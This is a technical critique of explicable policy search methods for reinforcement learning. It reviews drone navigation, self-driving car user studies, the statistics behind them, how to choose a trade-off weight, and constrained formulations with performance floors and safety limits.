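None of these numbers is above 0, which is consistent with the KL formula. They may include a factor of $\lambda$, but this would not change the order within each domain if Gong and Zhang used the same $\lambda$ for all four agents.

EPS still comes first in domains 1 and 2. In domain 3 the preference-only agent clearly beats it, with −0.03 against −2.08. In domain 4 EPS is third, behind policy shaping and the preference-only agent, but the differences are too small to establish an order. The standard deviations of policy shaping's return and score differ by 1.84, so the subtracted values must have a standard deviation of at least 1.84 across runs. Their average is therefore uncertain by at least 0.18, and EPS is only 0.20 behind.

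A lower rank for EPS on explicability wouldn't in itself be a failure, because EPS is supposed to balance the task against the observer's expectations. An agent that ignores the task should meet those expectations more easily. If the published numbers are values of the combined objective, EPS struck the best balance of the four in every domain, but that wouldn't show that it was the most explicable.

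The explicability scores obtained by subtraction match the routes well for EPS and the task-only agent. In domain 3 both take the icy path, and their scores are similar. In domain 4 only EPS takes the sandy path that the observer expects, and its explicability is 2.30 points higher while its return is 0.90 points lower. The detours in domains 1 and 2 also raise explicability by more than they lower return.

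The numbers make much less sense for agents that often fail. The preference-only agent's average return in domain 3 was −50.76, so it must have gone badly wrong on many runs. The observer expects it to cross the sand easily and reach the goal. If she thinks it will fail on 5% of runs and it fails on half of them, that difference alone would lower the KL score by 0.83, but according to the table the score can have fallen by at most 0.03.

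Policy shaping has the same problem in domain 3. If an agent chooses each of two actions half the time, and the observer expects them with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the agent loses about 0.51 points per step. After 100 such steps it would lose 51 points, but the subtracted number is −2.70. Heavy discounting or an error in the calculation could make the losses from a long run look this small.

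Gong's thesis describes the same experiments but doesn't settle the matter, because its table of explicability scores is an exact copy of its table of returns, including the standard deviations. By those numbers, the task-only agent would have the highest explicability in three of the four domains, but the text beside the table ranks EPS first in all four.

The navigation experiments are therefore good evidence that EPS changes an agent's route sensibly when the observer has false beliefs. They also suggest that the new routes are more explicable than those of an agent that ignores the observer. They don't show that EPS is more explicable than the preference-only agent or policy shaping, because neither the published scores nor the subtracted ones are reliable enough for that comparison.

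Even the differences between EPS and the task-only agent are modest. Gong and Zhang explain that they kept the observer's beliefs fairly close to the truth, so the optimal paths did not surprise her much. Larger errors in her beliefs would have shown more clearly how much explicability the method can gain and what it loses in exchange.

### A car on a sleety road

Gong and Zhang used a highway simulator for the study with people. A self-driving car follows another car in the same lane at the same speed, and the car in front suddenly slows down. The self-driving car can accelerate, brake, steer left, steer right or do nothing. Braking works well on a dry road but not on a sleety one, where changing lanes is the better choice.

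They expected people to overlook this because of *availability bias*, the tendency to overestimate how likely an event is when examples of it come easily to mind. Most drivers have braked on good roads far more often than on icy ones.

Fifteen people were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to provide the training data. They were also shown a collision, which nobody should prefer, as an attention check. One participant failed it, leaving 14.

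The participants first rated the importance of four aspects of driving on a five-point scale. The average ratings were 4.57 for the distance to the car in front, 3.78 for staying in the lane, 3.42 for speed and 3.28 for speed relative to nearby cars. Gong and Zhang used these ratings as weights in the engineered reward, so the "designer's" reward in this study came from the same people who supplied the expectations.

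Next the participants watched the car brake on a dry road. Gong and Zhang then told them it was a sleety day and showed them several clips in which the brakes worked to varying degrees. When asked which clip best matched their expectations, 12 of the 14 chose one in which the car slowed down effectively.

That is a large majority, but the procedure may have exaggerated the error. The participants had just seen the car brake successfully, so that example was fresh in their minds. Some may also have assumed that a self-driving car has good brakes and suitable tyres. The result shows that people can easily form the false belief in this experiment, but it is weaker evidence of what drivers believe when they see a sleety road while driving.

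Finally, the participants compared pairs of driving segments, and Gong and Zhang trained three agents. They left out policy shaping, which they had described as the closest competitor to EPS. The three agents behaved as follows when the car in front slowed down on the sleety road:

| Agent | Behaviour | Return | Mean rating (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPS | Brakes, then changes lanes | 11.0 | 7.6 (2.4) |
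| Preference-only | Brakes, stays in its lane and gets dangerously close | 9.6 | 5.9 (2.2) |
| Task-only | Changes lanes at once | 11.9 | 5.0 (2.3) |

The EPS agent, with $\lambda = 2.0$, had a return about 8% below the task-only agent's, while the preference-only agent's return was 19% below it. A new group of 15 people, who knew the road was sleety, rated each agent from 1 to 10. Gong and Zhang counted 11 of their responses as valid.

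EPS first does what people expect, then changes lanes if braking isn't enough. The preference-only agent learns both people's expectations and their dangerous mistake about the brakes.

### What 11 raters can show

Gong and Zhang tested the ratings with a one-way analysis of variance (ANOVA), which checks whether the averages of several groups differ by more than chance would explain. The result, $F(2,30) = 3.665$ with $p = 0.037$, was below their significance threshold of $p = 0.05$. By this test, the three agents' average ratings were not all the same. Differences between agents accounted for about 20% of the total variation in the ratings. That is a substantial effect for such a study, but the estimate is imprecise because there were only 11 raters.

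Gong's thesis gives 15 valid raters instead of 11, with the same averages and standard deviations. Eleven is almost certainly correct. The 30 in $F(2,30)$ is the number of ratings minus the number of agents, so there were 33 ratings, three from each of 11 people. The published averages and standard deviations also support 11, since they give an $F$ of about 3.6 for 11 raters but about 4.9 for 15.

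The test assumes that all 33 ratings are independent, but the same 11 people rated all three agents. Gong and Zhang checked two other assumptions, that the data are normally distributed and that the groups have equal variances, and found no problem with either. These checks can't detect ratings that come from the same person.

This mistake probably didn't create the result. If some raters score every car high and others score every car low, the ordinary test treats that difference as noise. A repeated-measures test compares each person's ratings with one another, so it would remove that noise and might show a stronger effect. Confirming this would require the individual ratings.

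A more serious gap is that Gong and Zhang report no tests comparing each pair of agents. ANOVA shows only that there is a difference somewhere among the three. A rough calculation from their averages and standard deviations, using Tukey's test to correct for multiple comparisons, suggests that two agents had to be about 2.4 points apart for the difference to be significant. EPS is 2.6 points ahead of the task-only agent, just over that threshold, but only 1.7 points ahead of the preference-only agent. This calculation also treats the ratings as independent. The study therefore provides some evidence that people liked EPS better than the task-only agent, but no firm evidence that they liked it better than the preference-only agent.

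The rating was a single number. Gong and Zhang cite *Four Years in Review* (Schrum, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) for the assumptions of ANOVA. *Four Years in Review* advises against running statistical tests on single rating questions, because one answer contains a lot of measurement error and captures only one side of a complex attitude. It recommends adding up the answers to at least four related questions, and reporting effect sizes and corrected comparisons.

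The driving study is not unusually weak for its field. Schrum and colleagues examined 110 papers from a leading conference on human-robot interaction and found only three that had both designed and tested their rating scales properly. More than half of the papers hadn't confirmed the assumptions of their statistical tests, which Gong and Zhang did at least partly.

The participants judged only one traffic situation, in which a car in front brakes on a slippery road, and gave each agent one rating. Recruiting more raters would not make up for testing a single situation. The participants may have liked something particular to that scene, such as when the EPS car changed lanes. The study does not show whether EPS would also do better at a junction, or when the safe manoeuvre looks much stranger than a lane change.

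It is also unclear whether the car's simulated dynamics were random. Gong and Zhang say in the main text that sleet made them more random, but in the appendix they describe the vehicles' dynamics as deterministic. Both could be true if they added randomness to a deterministic vehicle model for the sleety condition, but they don't say that they did. If the dynamics were deterministic, the study with people did not test how the method handles chance, and handling chance was one of the main reasons for extending explicable planning to reinforcement learning.

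### Expected or preferred?

Gong and Zhang describe asking people which of two segments is more expected, but in the appendix they say the driving participants had to select their "preferred behavior" from each pair. A caption in the same appendix uses the phrase "expectation-based preference", which could mean either. So it isn't clear which question the participants thought they were answering.

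An earlier workshop version, *Explicable Policy Search via Preference-Based Learning under Human Biases*, already mixed the two ideas. Its abstract describes the goal as respecting people's preferences for how an agent behaves, and the resulting behaviour as "more desirable".

The final ratings have the same problem. Gong and Zhang report them as showing which agent people found most preferable, and use them as evidence that EPS is explicable. But the preference-only agent was trained only on the participants' answers, so it should have had the highest rating if the raters were judging only how expected the decisions were. It was rated 1.7 points below EPS, probably because the raters could see that it was about to hit the car in front.

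This near miss may itself have been unexpected, since people thought the brakes would work. An observer who judges outcomes as well as actions might therefore find EPS more explicable. A simpler explanation is that people like to see a car slow down and move out of danger, whether or not they expected it to. The ratings can't show which explanation is right.

Gong and Zhang take the task-only agent's low rating as a sign of false beliefs. They argue that people who understood the road should have preferred this agent, because it had the highest return under a reward based on people's own priorities. However, those priorities came from a different group of people than the raters, and four importance ratings can't capture everything that matters in driving. A passenger who knows the road is icy may still dislike a sudden swerve. Gong and Zhang don't report asking the raters how well they thought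 the brakes would work. The answers would have shown whether the raters who expected effective braking were also the ones who disliked the swerve.

A better test would ask raters separately how much each car's behaviour surprised them and how good they thought it was. It would also include scenes where people expect a manoeuvre they dislike, because only then would an agent that had learned expectations behave differently from one that had learned preferences.

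## Choosing the trade-off weight

The trade-off weight λ determines how far an EPS agent departs from the best policy. With λ = 0, the car on the sleety road would change lanes at once, like the task-only agent, while a large enough λ would make it brake and stay in its lane, like the preference-only agent. Someone has to pick a value in between, because the expectation comparisons show which segment the observer finds more expected, but not how much task return the difference is worth.

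### What the number means

λ is an exchange rate between task return and log-likelihood under the human's model. If the log-likelihood of a flight rises by 1, the observer finds it about 2.72 times as likely. With λ = 2, the agent accepts a loss of up to 2 points of return for that. For a flight she finds ten times as likely, it accepts a loss of up to 2 × ln 10 = 4.6 points.

These are upper limits on how much return the agent will give up for each point of explicability, and it often gives up less. In navigation domain 4, the EPS agent gave up 0.90 points of return for an apparent gain of 2.30 in explicability, or about 0.39 points of return per point gained. If that gain includes a factor of λ, the agent gave up at most 1.10 points of return per point. Both figures are below the weight, which was at least 2.0, but the comparison is loose because the weight applied to normalised values.

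The exchange rate is easier to interpret when the observer is noisily rational and shares the designer's reward. The logarithm of her probability for a flight is then β times the return she thinks it has, minus a constant. Without the entropy terms, the drone maximises

$$R_A + \lambda\beta R_H$$

where $R_A$ is the true return and $R_H$ is the return in her model. The product λβ is the weight on her calculation relative to the true one. In the battery example β was 0.05, so λ = 20 counts both calculations equally.

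| Path | True return | Return in her model | Total, λ = 10 | Total, λ = 100 | Total, λ = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | −200 | 100 | −150 | 300 | **2300** |
| Zigzag | 20 | 90 | 65 | **470** | 2270 |
| Curve | 50 | 60 | **80** | 350 | 1550 |

The drone flies the curve if λ is below 20 and the zigzag if λ is between 20 and 440. Above 440 it flies straight, and its battery runs out on the way.

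### Why a value doesn't transfer

In the earlier example with routes A and B, the drone's choice changes at λ = 0.91, not 20. Part of the difference comes from the scale of the engineered rewards. If a designer multiplies every engineered reward by 10, the best task-only policy stays the same, but the designer must also multiply λ by 10 to keep the same balance with explicability.

Normalising $u_H$ causes a less visible problem. The two observers in the earlier example expected a left turn with probabilities 0.6 and 0.99, but after normalisation a left turn scores +1 and a right turn −1 for both. So with λ = 2, the agent will give up as much as 4 points of return to turn left for either observer. Turning left raises the log-likelihood by only 0.41 for the unsure observer and by 4.6 for the confident one, which means the agent gives up as much as 9.9 points per unit of log-likelihood for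 the first and 0.87 for the second. The same λ therefore lets the agent give up eleven times as much return per unit for the observer who would barely notice the difference.

The exchange rate can change during training. Early behaviour is erratic, so the values of $u_H$ are widely spread, but the spread may shrink as the agent improves. If the program then renormalises using recent data, a smaller difference in expectedness counts as one unit, so explicability gets more weight even though λ hasn't changed.

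The choice of λ also depends on how many decisions the agent makes. A drone that acts ten times a second collects ten times as many normalised values per flight as one that acts once a second, but gets the same bonus for arriving. A larger λ also magnifies the arbitrary constant in $u_H$. On the navigation courses each step carries a 1-point penalty, so with λ = 2.5 any step with a normalised value above 0.4 adds to the total reward, and the agent can gain by taking more steps than it needs.

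### How Gong and Zhang set it

Gong and Zhang varied λ from 0 to 3 in all four navigation domains. Low values produced paths close to the task-only agent's, and higher values moved them towards the path the observer expected. The learned $u_H$ therefore changed behaviour as intended. But Gong and Zhang present the results as drawings of paths, without the return and explicability score for each λ, so the sweep doesn't show how much task performance fell as the paths changed.

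The paper recommends setting λ separately for each domain and leaves automatic tuning to future work. Its hand-picked values were similar for navigation (2.0 to 2.8) and driving (2.0), but this is not evidence that 2 is a good default. The task-only agent's return was about 95 on the navigation courses and 11.9 on the road, so the same weight could have a very different effect in each domain.

### The frontier for two routes

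In the two-route example, route A returns 10 and has a probability of 0.1 in the human's model, while B returns 8 and has a probability of 0.9. The formula for the best policy with entropy gives the left half of this table. Without entropy, the drone always takes the route with the higher weighted total.

| λ | Flights on B, with entropy | Return | KL score | Route without entropy | Return | KL score |
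|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | 9.72 | −1.58 | A | 10 | −2.30 |
| 1 | 55% | 8.90 | −0.41 | B | 8 | −0.11 |
| 2 | 77% | 8.46 | −0.07 | B | 8 | −0.11 |

On a graph with return on the horizontal axis and the KL score on the vertical axis, the policies with entropy form a smooth curve. The drone always takes A at the lower right end and copies the observer's probabilities at the upper left end, where the return is 8.2 and the score is 0. As the score rises, return falls slowly at first and then faster. Moving from "always A" to the policy for λ = 0.5 loses 0.39 points of return per point of score gained, while moving from the policy for λ = 2 to the upper left end loses 3.6. At every point on the curve, λ equals the return lost per point of score gained in the next small improvement.

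This curve is a *Pareto front*. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a policy as Pareto optimal if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. "Always B" is not Pareto optimal when the KL score measures explicability, because the policy for λ = 2 has a higher return and a higher score.

Without entropy, explicability is just the average log-likelihood, and the front is a straight line between "always A" and "always B". At the switching point, λ = 2/ln 9 = 0.91, every mixture of the two routes has the same total, so a designer who wants a particular mixture can't get it by adjusting λ. Qiu and colleagues consider this a practical weakness of weighted sums.

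### A compromise that no weight selects

Weighted sums can also pass over a sensible compromise. Suppose there is a third route, C, and the observer's probabilities are now 0.1 for A, 0.2 for C and 0.7 for B. The totals without entropy are as follows:

| Route | Return | Total, λ = 0.5 | Total, λ = 1.03 | Total, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | **8.85** | **7.63** | 5.39 |
| C | 9 | 8.20 | 7.34 | 5.78 |
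| B | 8 | 7.82 | **7.63** | **7.29** |

No value of λ makes C the best choice, even though C has a higher return than B and is more expected than A. This is because a drone that tossed a coin to choose between A and B would have the same average return as C, 9, and a higher average log-likelihood, −1.33 compared with −1.61.

Qiu and colleagues prove that, in tasks with finitely many states and actions, weighted sums with positive weights can reach every Pareto-optimal policy if policies can be random. Weighted sums can miss some of these policies when each policy must always choose the same action in the same situation. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) nevertheless describes linear weighting as by far the most popular way to combine objectives in such problems.

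Whether the omission matters depends on how many flights the observer sees. The coin toss beats C on average, but an observer who watches one flight has a 50% chance of seeing A, the route she considered least likely. A designer who wants consistent behaviour might reasonably prefer C. The entropy terms don't solve this, because they never make the drone take C every time. With λ = 1, it takes C on 27% of flights.

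*Tchebycheff scalarisation* can select C. It measures how far each policy falls short of the best possible value on each objective, multiplies the shortfalls by weights, and picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. Route A falls short by 0 in return and 1.95 in log-likelihood, B by 2 and 0, and C by 1 and 1.25. With equal weights, the largest shortfall is 1.95 for A, 2 for B and 1.25 for C, so the method selects C if the drone has to stick to one route.

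This method is harder to use in training. It requires finding the best value for each objective, and Soft Actor-Critic can't optimise the largest shortfall directly because it isn't a sum of rewards over steps. Qiu and colleagues provide algorithms for stochastic policies, but leave finding efficient ones for deterministic policies as an open question.

### Training a range of policies

The most direct way to choose λ is to train a policy for each of several values, measure its return and explicability, and let the designer or operator pick one from the resulting curve. The curve shows how much return they would give up for more explicability. But each value requires at least one training run, and probably several, because runs with the same settings can end differently. The observer may also have to answer new questions, because each policy produces behaviour that the others didn't. To measure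 explicability, the designer has to use $u_H$ or ask people for ratings, because nobody can calculate a KL score for a real person.

In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) avoid the repeated training with one policy that covers the whole range of weights. Their simulated robot searches a house for an object, and its reward is a weighted sum of five objectives: saving time, taking a direct path, exploring the house, inspecting objects and staying safe. Each training episode uses random weights, which the policy receives as an input. After 130 million training steps in 10,000 simulated houses, a user can change the weights without further training. When Hwang and colleagues raised the safety weight from 0.2 to 0.9, the safety reward rose and the exploration reward fell.

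They also trained a separate policy for each priority, with mixed results. The policy with a fourfold weight on taking a direct path scored 0.515 on that objective, below the 0.581 of an ordinary policy with no special priorities. A designer who drew a curve from separate runs could therefore find its points in the wrong order. With the single policy, the same fourfold weight raised the score from 0.589 to 0.907. (Several entries for one of the separate policies match the ordinary policy's to three decimal places, which suggests a copying error, so this comparison needs some caution.)

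EPS could use the same approach by drawing λ at random for each episode and giving it to the actor and critic. The operator could then adjust λ after training, but would still need a way to choose its value.

### Inferring the weight from comparisons

People's choices between complete runs can reveal how they weight the objectives. Hwang and colleagues add up each objective's rewards over a run, multiply the sums by unknown weights, and put the totals into the Bradley–Terry formula. They then find the weights that best predict the person's choices. EPS would require finding only one ratio. Suppose a person who knows about the wind prefers the zigzag to the curve. She has given up 30 points of return for a rise of 1.5 in log-likelihood, so her λ is probably above 20. If she also prefers the zigzag to the straight path, she has refused to give up 220 points for a rise of 0.5, so her λ is probably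 below 440.

Hwang and colleagues found that people gave more informative answers when comparing small groups of trajectories, each group made with different weights. The researchers used cosine similarity to measure how closely the inferred weights matched those chosen by experts. It equals 1 when two sets of weights have the same proportions. Participants then read a scenario, such as finding an object at midnight without waking a child, and chose between a trajectory made for that scenario and one made for another. The win rate is how often they chose the matching trajectory, so guessing would give 50%.

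| Source of the weights | Answers | Trajectories watched | Similarity to expert weights | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pairs | 50 | 100 | 0.358 | 55.2% |
| Groups of two | 25 | 100 | 0.935 | 65.0% |
| Groups of five | 10 | 100 | 0.862 | 58.8% |
| One demonstration | – | – | 0.707 | 55.6% |
| Written instruction, read by ChatGPT | – | – | 0.614 | 60.0% |

Groups of two did best on both measures. Single pairs needed 500 answers to reach a similarity of 0.897. Groups of two required fewer answers but no less viewing time, since all three comparison methods in the table required people to watch 100 trajectories.

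The similarity scores make the results look better than they are. In one of the worked examples that experts wrote for ChatGPT, the main objective gets a weight of 0.6 and the other four get 0.1 each. Five equal weights would have a similarity of 0.71 to that answer. If the experts' weights for the test scenarios followed roughly the same pattern, the single demonstration did no better than a guess that ignores the user.

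Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2024) report in *Supplementary Material for Promptable Behaviors* that the win rates come from five people, who each judged 50 pairs per method, and that paired tests gave an average *p* of 0.021. With 250 judgements per method, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points if the judgements are independent. The 65.0% for groups of two is clearly above chance, but the 55.2% for single pairs might not be.

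Here the people answering the questions determine the weight, and the method works only if they understand the question. To fit λ, they have to say which flight they would prefer overall. If they instead say which flight is more expected, $u_H$ alone will explain their answers, and the fitted λ will be far too high. Errors in $u_H$ also affect the estimate. Hwang and colleagues also assume that a person's weights stay constant and that a weighted sum describes her preferences. A weighted sum doesn't describe the preferences of someone who tolerates small surprises but hates large ones.

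### A weight that varies by state

A designer might want the drone to behave predictably near people and efficiently over an empty field. Gong and Zhang suggest a state-dependent trade-off for future work but don't propose a method. The simplest version would replace λ with a function λ(s), so the reward at each step becomes $r_A + \lambda(s)\,u_H$. The designer would have to write this function or learn it from many more comparisons.

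Varying λ by state is risky because the agent can choose which states it visits. Suppose λ is 10 near people and 1 elsewhere, and the observer expects the drone's normal action with probability 0.8. With true log-probabilities, that action incurs a penalty of 2.2 points per step near people and 0.22 elsewhere. The drone would learn to keep away from people instead of behaving predictably around them. If normalisation made the value of the normal action positive, the drone would instead be rewarded for hovering near them. An exact $u_H$ with both entropy terms would avoid both problems, because behaviour that fully matched the observer's expectations would then incur no penalty in any state.

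### Who should set it

The observer knows best how much a surprise bothers her, but if she has false beliefs, she doesn't know how much return the agent loses by avoiding it. An observer who thinks the air is still would raise λ above 440, because she believes the straight path is also the most efficient. Most participants in the driving study expected the brakes to work on sleet, so they too might have chosen a dangerously high weight. Showing people the true return of each flight before they choose would help, though it could also correct the false belief that made the trade-off necessary. The designer could avoid this by asking a separate group of informed people to choose the weight.

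An operator who runs the drone every day knows the local conditions and has to deal with the extra battery use, but may set λ too low because the surprises affect other people. The designer understands the scale of the rewards and can test for dangerous values of λ, but doesn't know who will be watching or how much surprises will bother them.

Gong and Zhang argue that even a perfect estimate of the user's reward shouldn't replace the engineered one, because people have biases and misunderstand the task. They give the example of a car that adapts to its owner's feedback while still meeting standard safety requirements. They accept that EPS will sometimes override what a user wants, and think a real system should tell the user why.

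The same division of labour makes sense for λ. The designer should set the permitted range, since finding the value at which the battery runs out requires knowing the true dynamics. The operator can then choose a value within that range, based on how much informed observers say surprises bother them. In the battery example, the range would have to stop well short of 440, and a change in the wind would move that limit. A designer who can't accept any failed flights is better off setting a minimum return directly.

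## Replacing the weight with a performance floor and safety limits

In Safe Explicable Policy Search (SEPS), the designer sets a *performance floor* $d_0$ instead of a trade-off weight. The floor is the lowest average task return that the agent's policy may have. The designer also assigns a cost $C_i$ to each danger, such as a collision, and sets a limit $d_i$ on its average total. Within these bounds, the agent's behaviour should be as expected as possible. Hanni and colleagues write the problem as

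$$\max_\pi\; J_{u_H}(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{r_A}(\pi) \ge d_0 \quad\text{and}\quad J_{C_i}(\pi) \le d_i$$

where $J_f(\pi)$ is the average discounted sum of $f$ over the agent's runs in the real environment. They also considered keeping the weighted sum from EPS and adding only the safety limits. They rejected this because an agent could still neglect its task whenever the gain in explicability made up for the lost return.

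The battery example shows why SEPS needs safety limits as well as a floor. In the real wind, the straight path returns −200, the zigzag 20 and the curve 50. If the designer sets the floor at 0 to rule out the straight path, the drone can still fly straight occasionally, because the floor applies to its average return. A drone that zigzags on ten flights out of eleven and flies straight on the other has an average return of 0, and its flights are on average slightly more expected than if it always zigzagged. The best policy under this floor therefore runs out of battery on one flight in eleven. If the designer adds a cost of 1 for an empty battery and sets the limit on that cost to 0, the best policy is to zigzag every time.

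### What the floor changes

In the two-route example, route A returns 10 and the observer expects it with probability 0.1, while route B, the detour, returns 8 and the observer expects it with probability 0.9. With a floor of 9, the drone takes each route half the time. If it took B more often, its average return would fall below 9.

Random policies like this are normal for constrained problems. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, found that following them sometimes made an agent wander at random. Whenever the policy proposed several actions, they had the agent take the one that best served the safety objective. A similar rule that favoured task return would make the drone take A every time and lose all the explicability that the floor was meant to allow.

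The floor's *multiplier* is the amount by which the objective would improve if the designer lowered the floor by one point. With a floor of 8.9, the drone could take B on 55% of flights instead of 50%. Each flight moved from A to B raises the log-likelihood by $\ln 9 = 2.20$, so the average rises by 0.11, or 1.10 per point of return. This multiplier is the inverse of 0.91, the trade-off weight at which the drone's choice flips from A to B, because maximising $J_{u_H} + \nu J_{r_A}$ gives the same policy as maximising $J_{r_A} + \lambda J_{u_H}$ with $\lambda = 1/\nu$. Unlike the weight alone, however, the floor can select the even split.

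The exchange rate between return and explicability therefore still exists, but the optimiser calculates it from the floor, which is in units of return. An engineer may well know that a flight with a return below 9 arrives too late to be useful, but she is much less likely to know what one unit of log-likelihood is worth. The scale of $u_H$ also no longer matters, because multiplying $u_H$ by any positive number doesn't change the best policy. This removes the trouble that normalisation caused for λ, although the arbitrary constant in $u_H$ still matters when runs can end early. If $u_H$ is badly wrong, the loss in return is at most the gap between the best return and the floor.

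The drawback is that the agent may use up that whole gap for almost no gain in explicability. Suppose the observer finds the routes nearly equally likely, with a probability of 0.49 for A and 0.51 for B. With a floor of 9, the drone still takes B half the time, giving up 1 point of return to raise the average log-likelihood by 0.02. An EPS agent without entropy terms would do that only if λ were at least 50. The multiplier is worth checking after training, because the designer could spot this problem from its low value, now just 0.02.

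Someone still has to choose the floor, and *Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2024) suggests deriving it from a behaviour that would be barely acceptable. In one of the paper's test worlds, an agent walks along a cliff to a goal. The shortest path returns 94, the longest sensible detour returns 90, and any fall returns far less, so the paper suggests a floor of about 90, or 95.7% of the best return.

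### The earlier method for known models

Safe Explicable Planning requires the designer to supply both the agent's model and the human's model in full. It looks for the policy with the highest return in the human's model, on the assumption that the observer finds such a policy the most expected. The policy must also satisfy

$$V^\pi(s) \ge \delta\, V^*(s) \quad\text{for every state } s$$

where $V^\pi(s)$ is its real return from state $s$, $V^*(s)$ is the best possible one, and the designer picks δ between 0 and 1. This is stricter than the floor in SEPS, because good results from one state can't make up for poor ones from another. It also makes sense only for positive returns. If the best possible return is −10 and δ is 0.9, a policy needs at least −9, which even the best policy can't achieve.

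The policies are deterministic, so the drone can't mix routes. In the earlier three-route example, where route C returns 9, a bound of 0.9 makes the drone take C every time, a compromise that no trade-off weight could produce.

Standard solvers for constrained problems track how often the agent takes each action in each state. These frequencies differ between the agent's model and the human's model, so the solvers don't apply. Hanni and colleagues search through policies instead. They first remove every action that would violate the bound even if the agent acted perfectly afterwards. Their exact search then starts from the agent's best policy, changes one action at a time to one that is no better for the task, and abandons a branch once it violates the bound. They prove that this search finds every undominated policy. A policy is undominated if no other policy within the bound does at least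 as well from every state in the human's model and better from some state.

Their faster, greedy search starts from the same policy and changes an action only if the return in the human's model doesn't fall and the bound still holds. This search can end at a dominated policy, as an invented example shows, although Hanni and colleagues claim that it never does. A robot in a hall can go left or right. The left door leads through a kitchen, where the robot can take a short or a long way round the table, and the right door leads straight out. The observer mistakenly thinks that the right door leads through the kitchen and the left door leads straight out.

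| Policy | Real return from hall | Real return from kitchen | Human's model, from hall | Human's model, from kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, short way | 50 | 100 | 55 | 50 |
| Left, long way | 40 | 90 | 55 | 60 |
| Right, short way | 46 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Right, long way | 46 | 90 | 60 | 60 |

With δ = 0.9, a policy needs real returns of at least 45 from the hall and 90 from the kitchen. The greedy search starts at "left, short way". Changing to the long way would lower the hall's real return to 40, below its bound of 45, and changing to the right door would lower the return in the human's model from 55 to 50. The search therefore stops, even though "right, long way" meets the bound and has higher returns in the human's model from both places. The exact search reaches that policy through "right, short way".

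The greedy search is still attractive because the exact search is so slow. Even a cliff world of 4 by 5 squares has about 4.3 billion policies. With δ = 0.90, the exact search evaluated about 149,000 of them in 90 minutes on a laptop and found three undominated policies. The greedy search evaluated 19 policies in about a second. For larger worlds, Hanni and colleagues grouped similar states and required the same action in every state of a group, so the guarantees hold only if the grouping is right.

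The resulting behaviour was sensible. In the cliff worlds, the observer believed that the agent might slip, and the agent moved away from the edge, though less far than she expected. In a cave game, the agent's best policy collected two coins close to a monster, while the policy the human expected avoided the monster and collected only one. With δ = 0.90, the agent collected both from a greater distance. (Hanni and colleagues chose this policy from a large set because it kept the greatest average distance, so part of the effect comes from their selection.)

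They also tested a physical robot that fetched a napkin. The user expected it beside her plate, but a vase was in the way, so the best plan left the napkin farther from her. With δ = 0.85, the robot drove its base around to her side and put the napkin by the plate. With δ = 0.80, it moved the vase first. In all these tests, the researchers specified the human's model themselves, and they report no ratings from observers.

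### From two models to one

SEPS replaces the human's model with the surrogate reward $u_H$ and evaluates it on the agent's real runs. The objective and the constraints now use the same dynamics, so SEPS is an ordinary constrained problem. It also works with continuous states and actions, where listing every policy is impossible.

Hanni and colleagues solve this constrained problem with the algorithm from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017). That paper gives good evidence that constraints are easier to set than weights. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone. With a fixed penalty of 1 for leaving the zone, the robot left it very often, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. When they used a constraint instead, the algorithm found a suitable penalty by itself.

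### One update, step by step

Constrained policy optimisation improves a neural-network policy through many small changes to its parameters. In SEPS, each update works as follows:

1. The agent acts with its current policy, and the program estimates the policy's average surrogate reward, task return and safety cost.
2. The program estimates how each of these would respond to a small change $x$ in the parameters. It treats the responses as straight lines with slopes $g$ for the surrogate reward, $b_0$ for task return and $b_1$ for safety cost.
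3. It limits the size of the change, because the straight lines are accurate only near the current policy. The permitted area is the *trust region*, $\frac{1}{2}x^T H x \le \varepsilon$, where the matrix $H$ measures how much a change in the parameters alters the policy's choice of actions.
4. It finds the change within the trust region that raises the surrogate reward most while keeping the predicted return above the floor and the predicted cost below the limit.
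5. It tests this change against the data and shortens it if the estimates still violate a constraint. (Achiam and colleagues include this check because the straight lines are only approximate.)

When the best change reaches the edge of the trust region, it has the form

$$x = \frac{1}{\eta}\,H^{-1}\left(g + \nu_0 b_0 - \nu_1 b_1\right)$$

Here $\nu_0$, $\nu_1$ and $\eta$ are the multipliers for the floor, the safety limit and the trust region, respectively. Each update in effect calculates a new trade-off weight, $1/\nu_0$.

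A constraint that doesn't restrict the step has a multiplier of 0, so with one floor and one safety limit there are four cases. Suppose a drone's policy has only two parameters. Raising the first by one unit makes the drone's flight more expected, but lowers its return by 1 and raises its safety cost by 1. The second is the drone's speed, and raising it by one unit raises both the return and the safety cost by 1 without affecting how expected the flight is. The trust region is a circle of radius 1.

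| Return above the floor | Cost below the limit | Active constraints | Change in expectedness parameter | Change in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | None | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2 | Floor | 0.8 | +0.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | Safety limit | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Both | 0.2 | 0 |

The drone speeds up when only the floor is active, to recover some of the return it loses by flying as expected, and slows down when only the safety limit is active. When both are active, it can do neither, and the step is much smaller.

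Hanni and colleagues derive formulas for these four cases. The number of cases doubles with each extra constraint, so ten constraints would mean 1,024. The original algorithm, by Achiam and colleagues, can handle any number of constraints by using a numerical solver to find one multiplier per constraint and one for the trust region. Only its closed-form solution is limited to one constraint, though Hanni and colleagues describe the whole algorithm that way. They tried a general-purpose solver instead of their formulas and found it too slow to produce results in a reasonable time. This is surprising with only three multipliers to find, unless they gave the solver the original problem with all the network's parameters.

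### Recovering from a violation

Estimation errors can still push a policy below the floor or over a safety limit. When this happens, SEPS temporarily ignores the surrogate reward and changes the parameters in the direction that reduces the violation fastest. If the policy violates both constraints, SEPS calculates a correction for each and combines them. In the example with two parameters, the two corrections would change the speed in opposite directions, so the main effect would be to make the drone's flight less expected.

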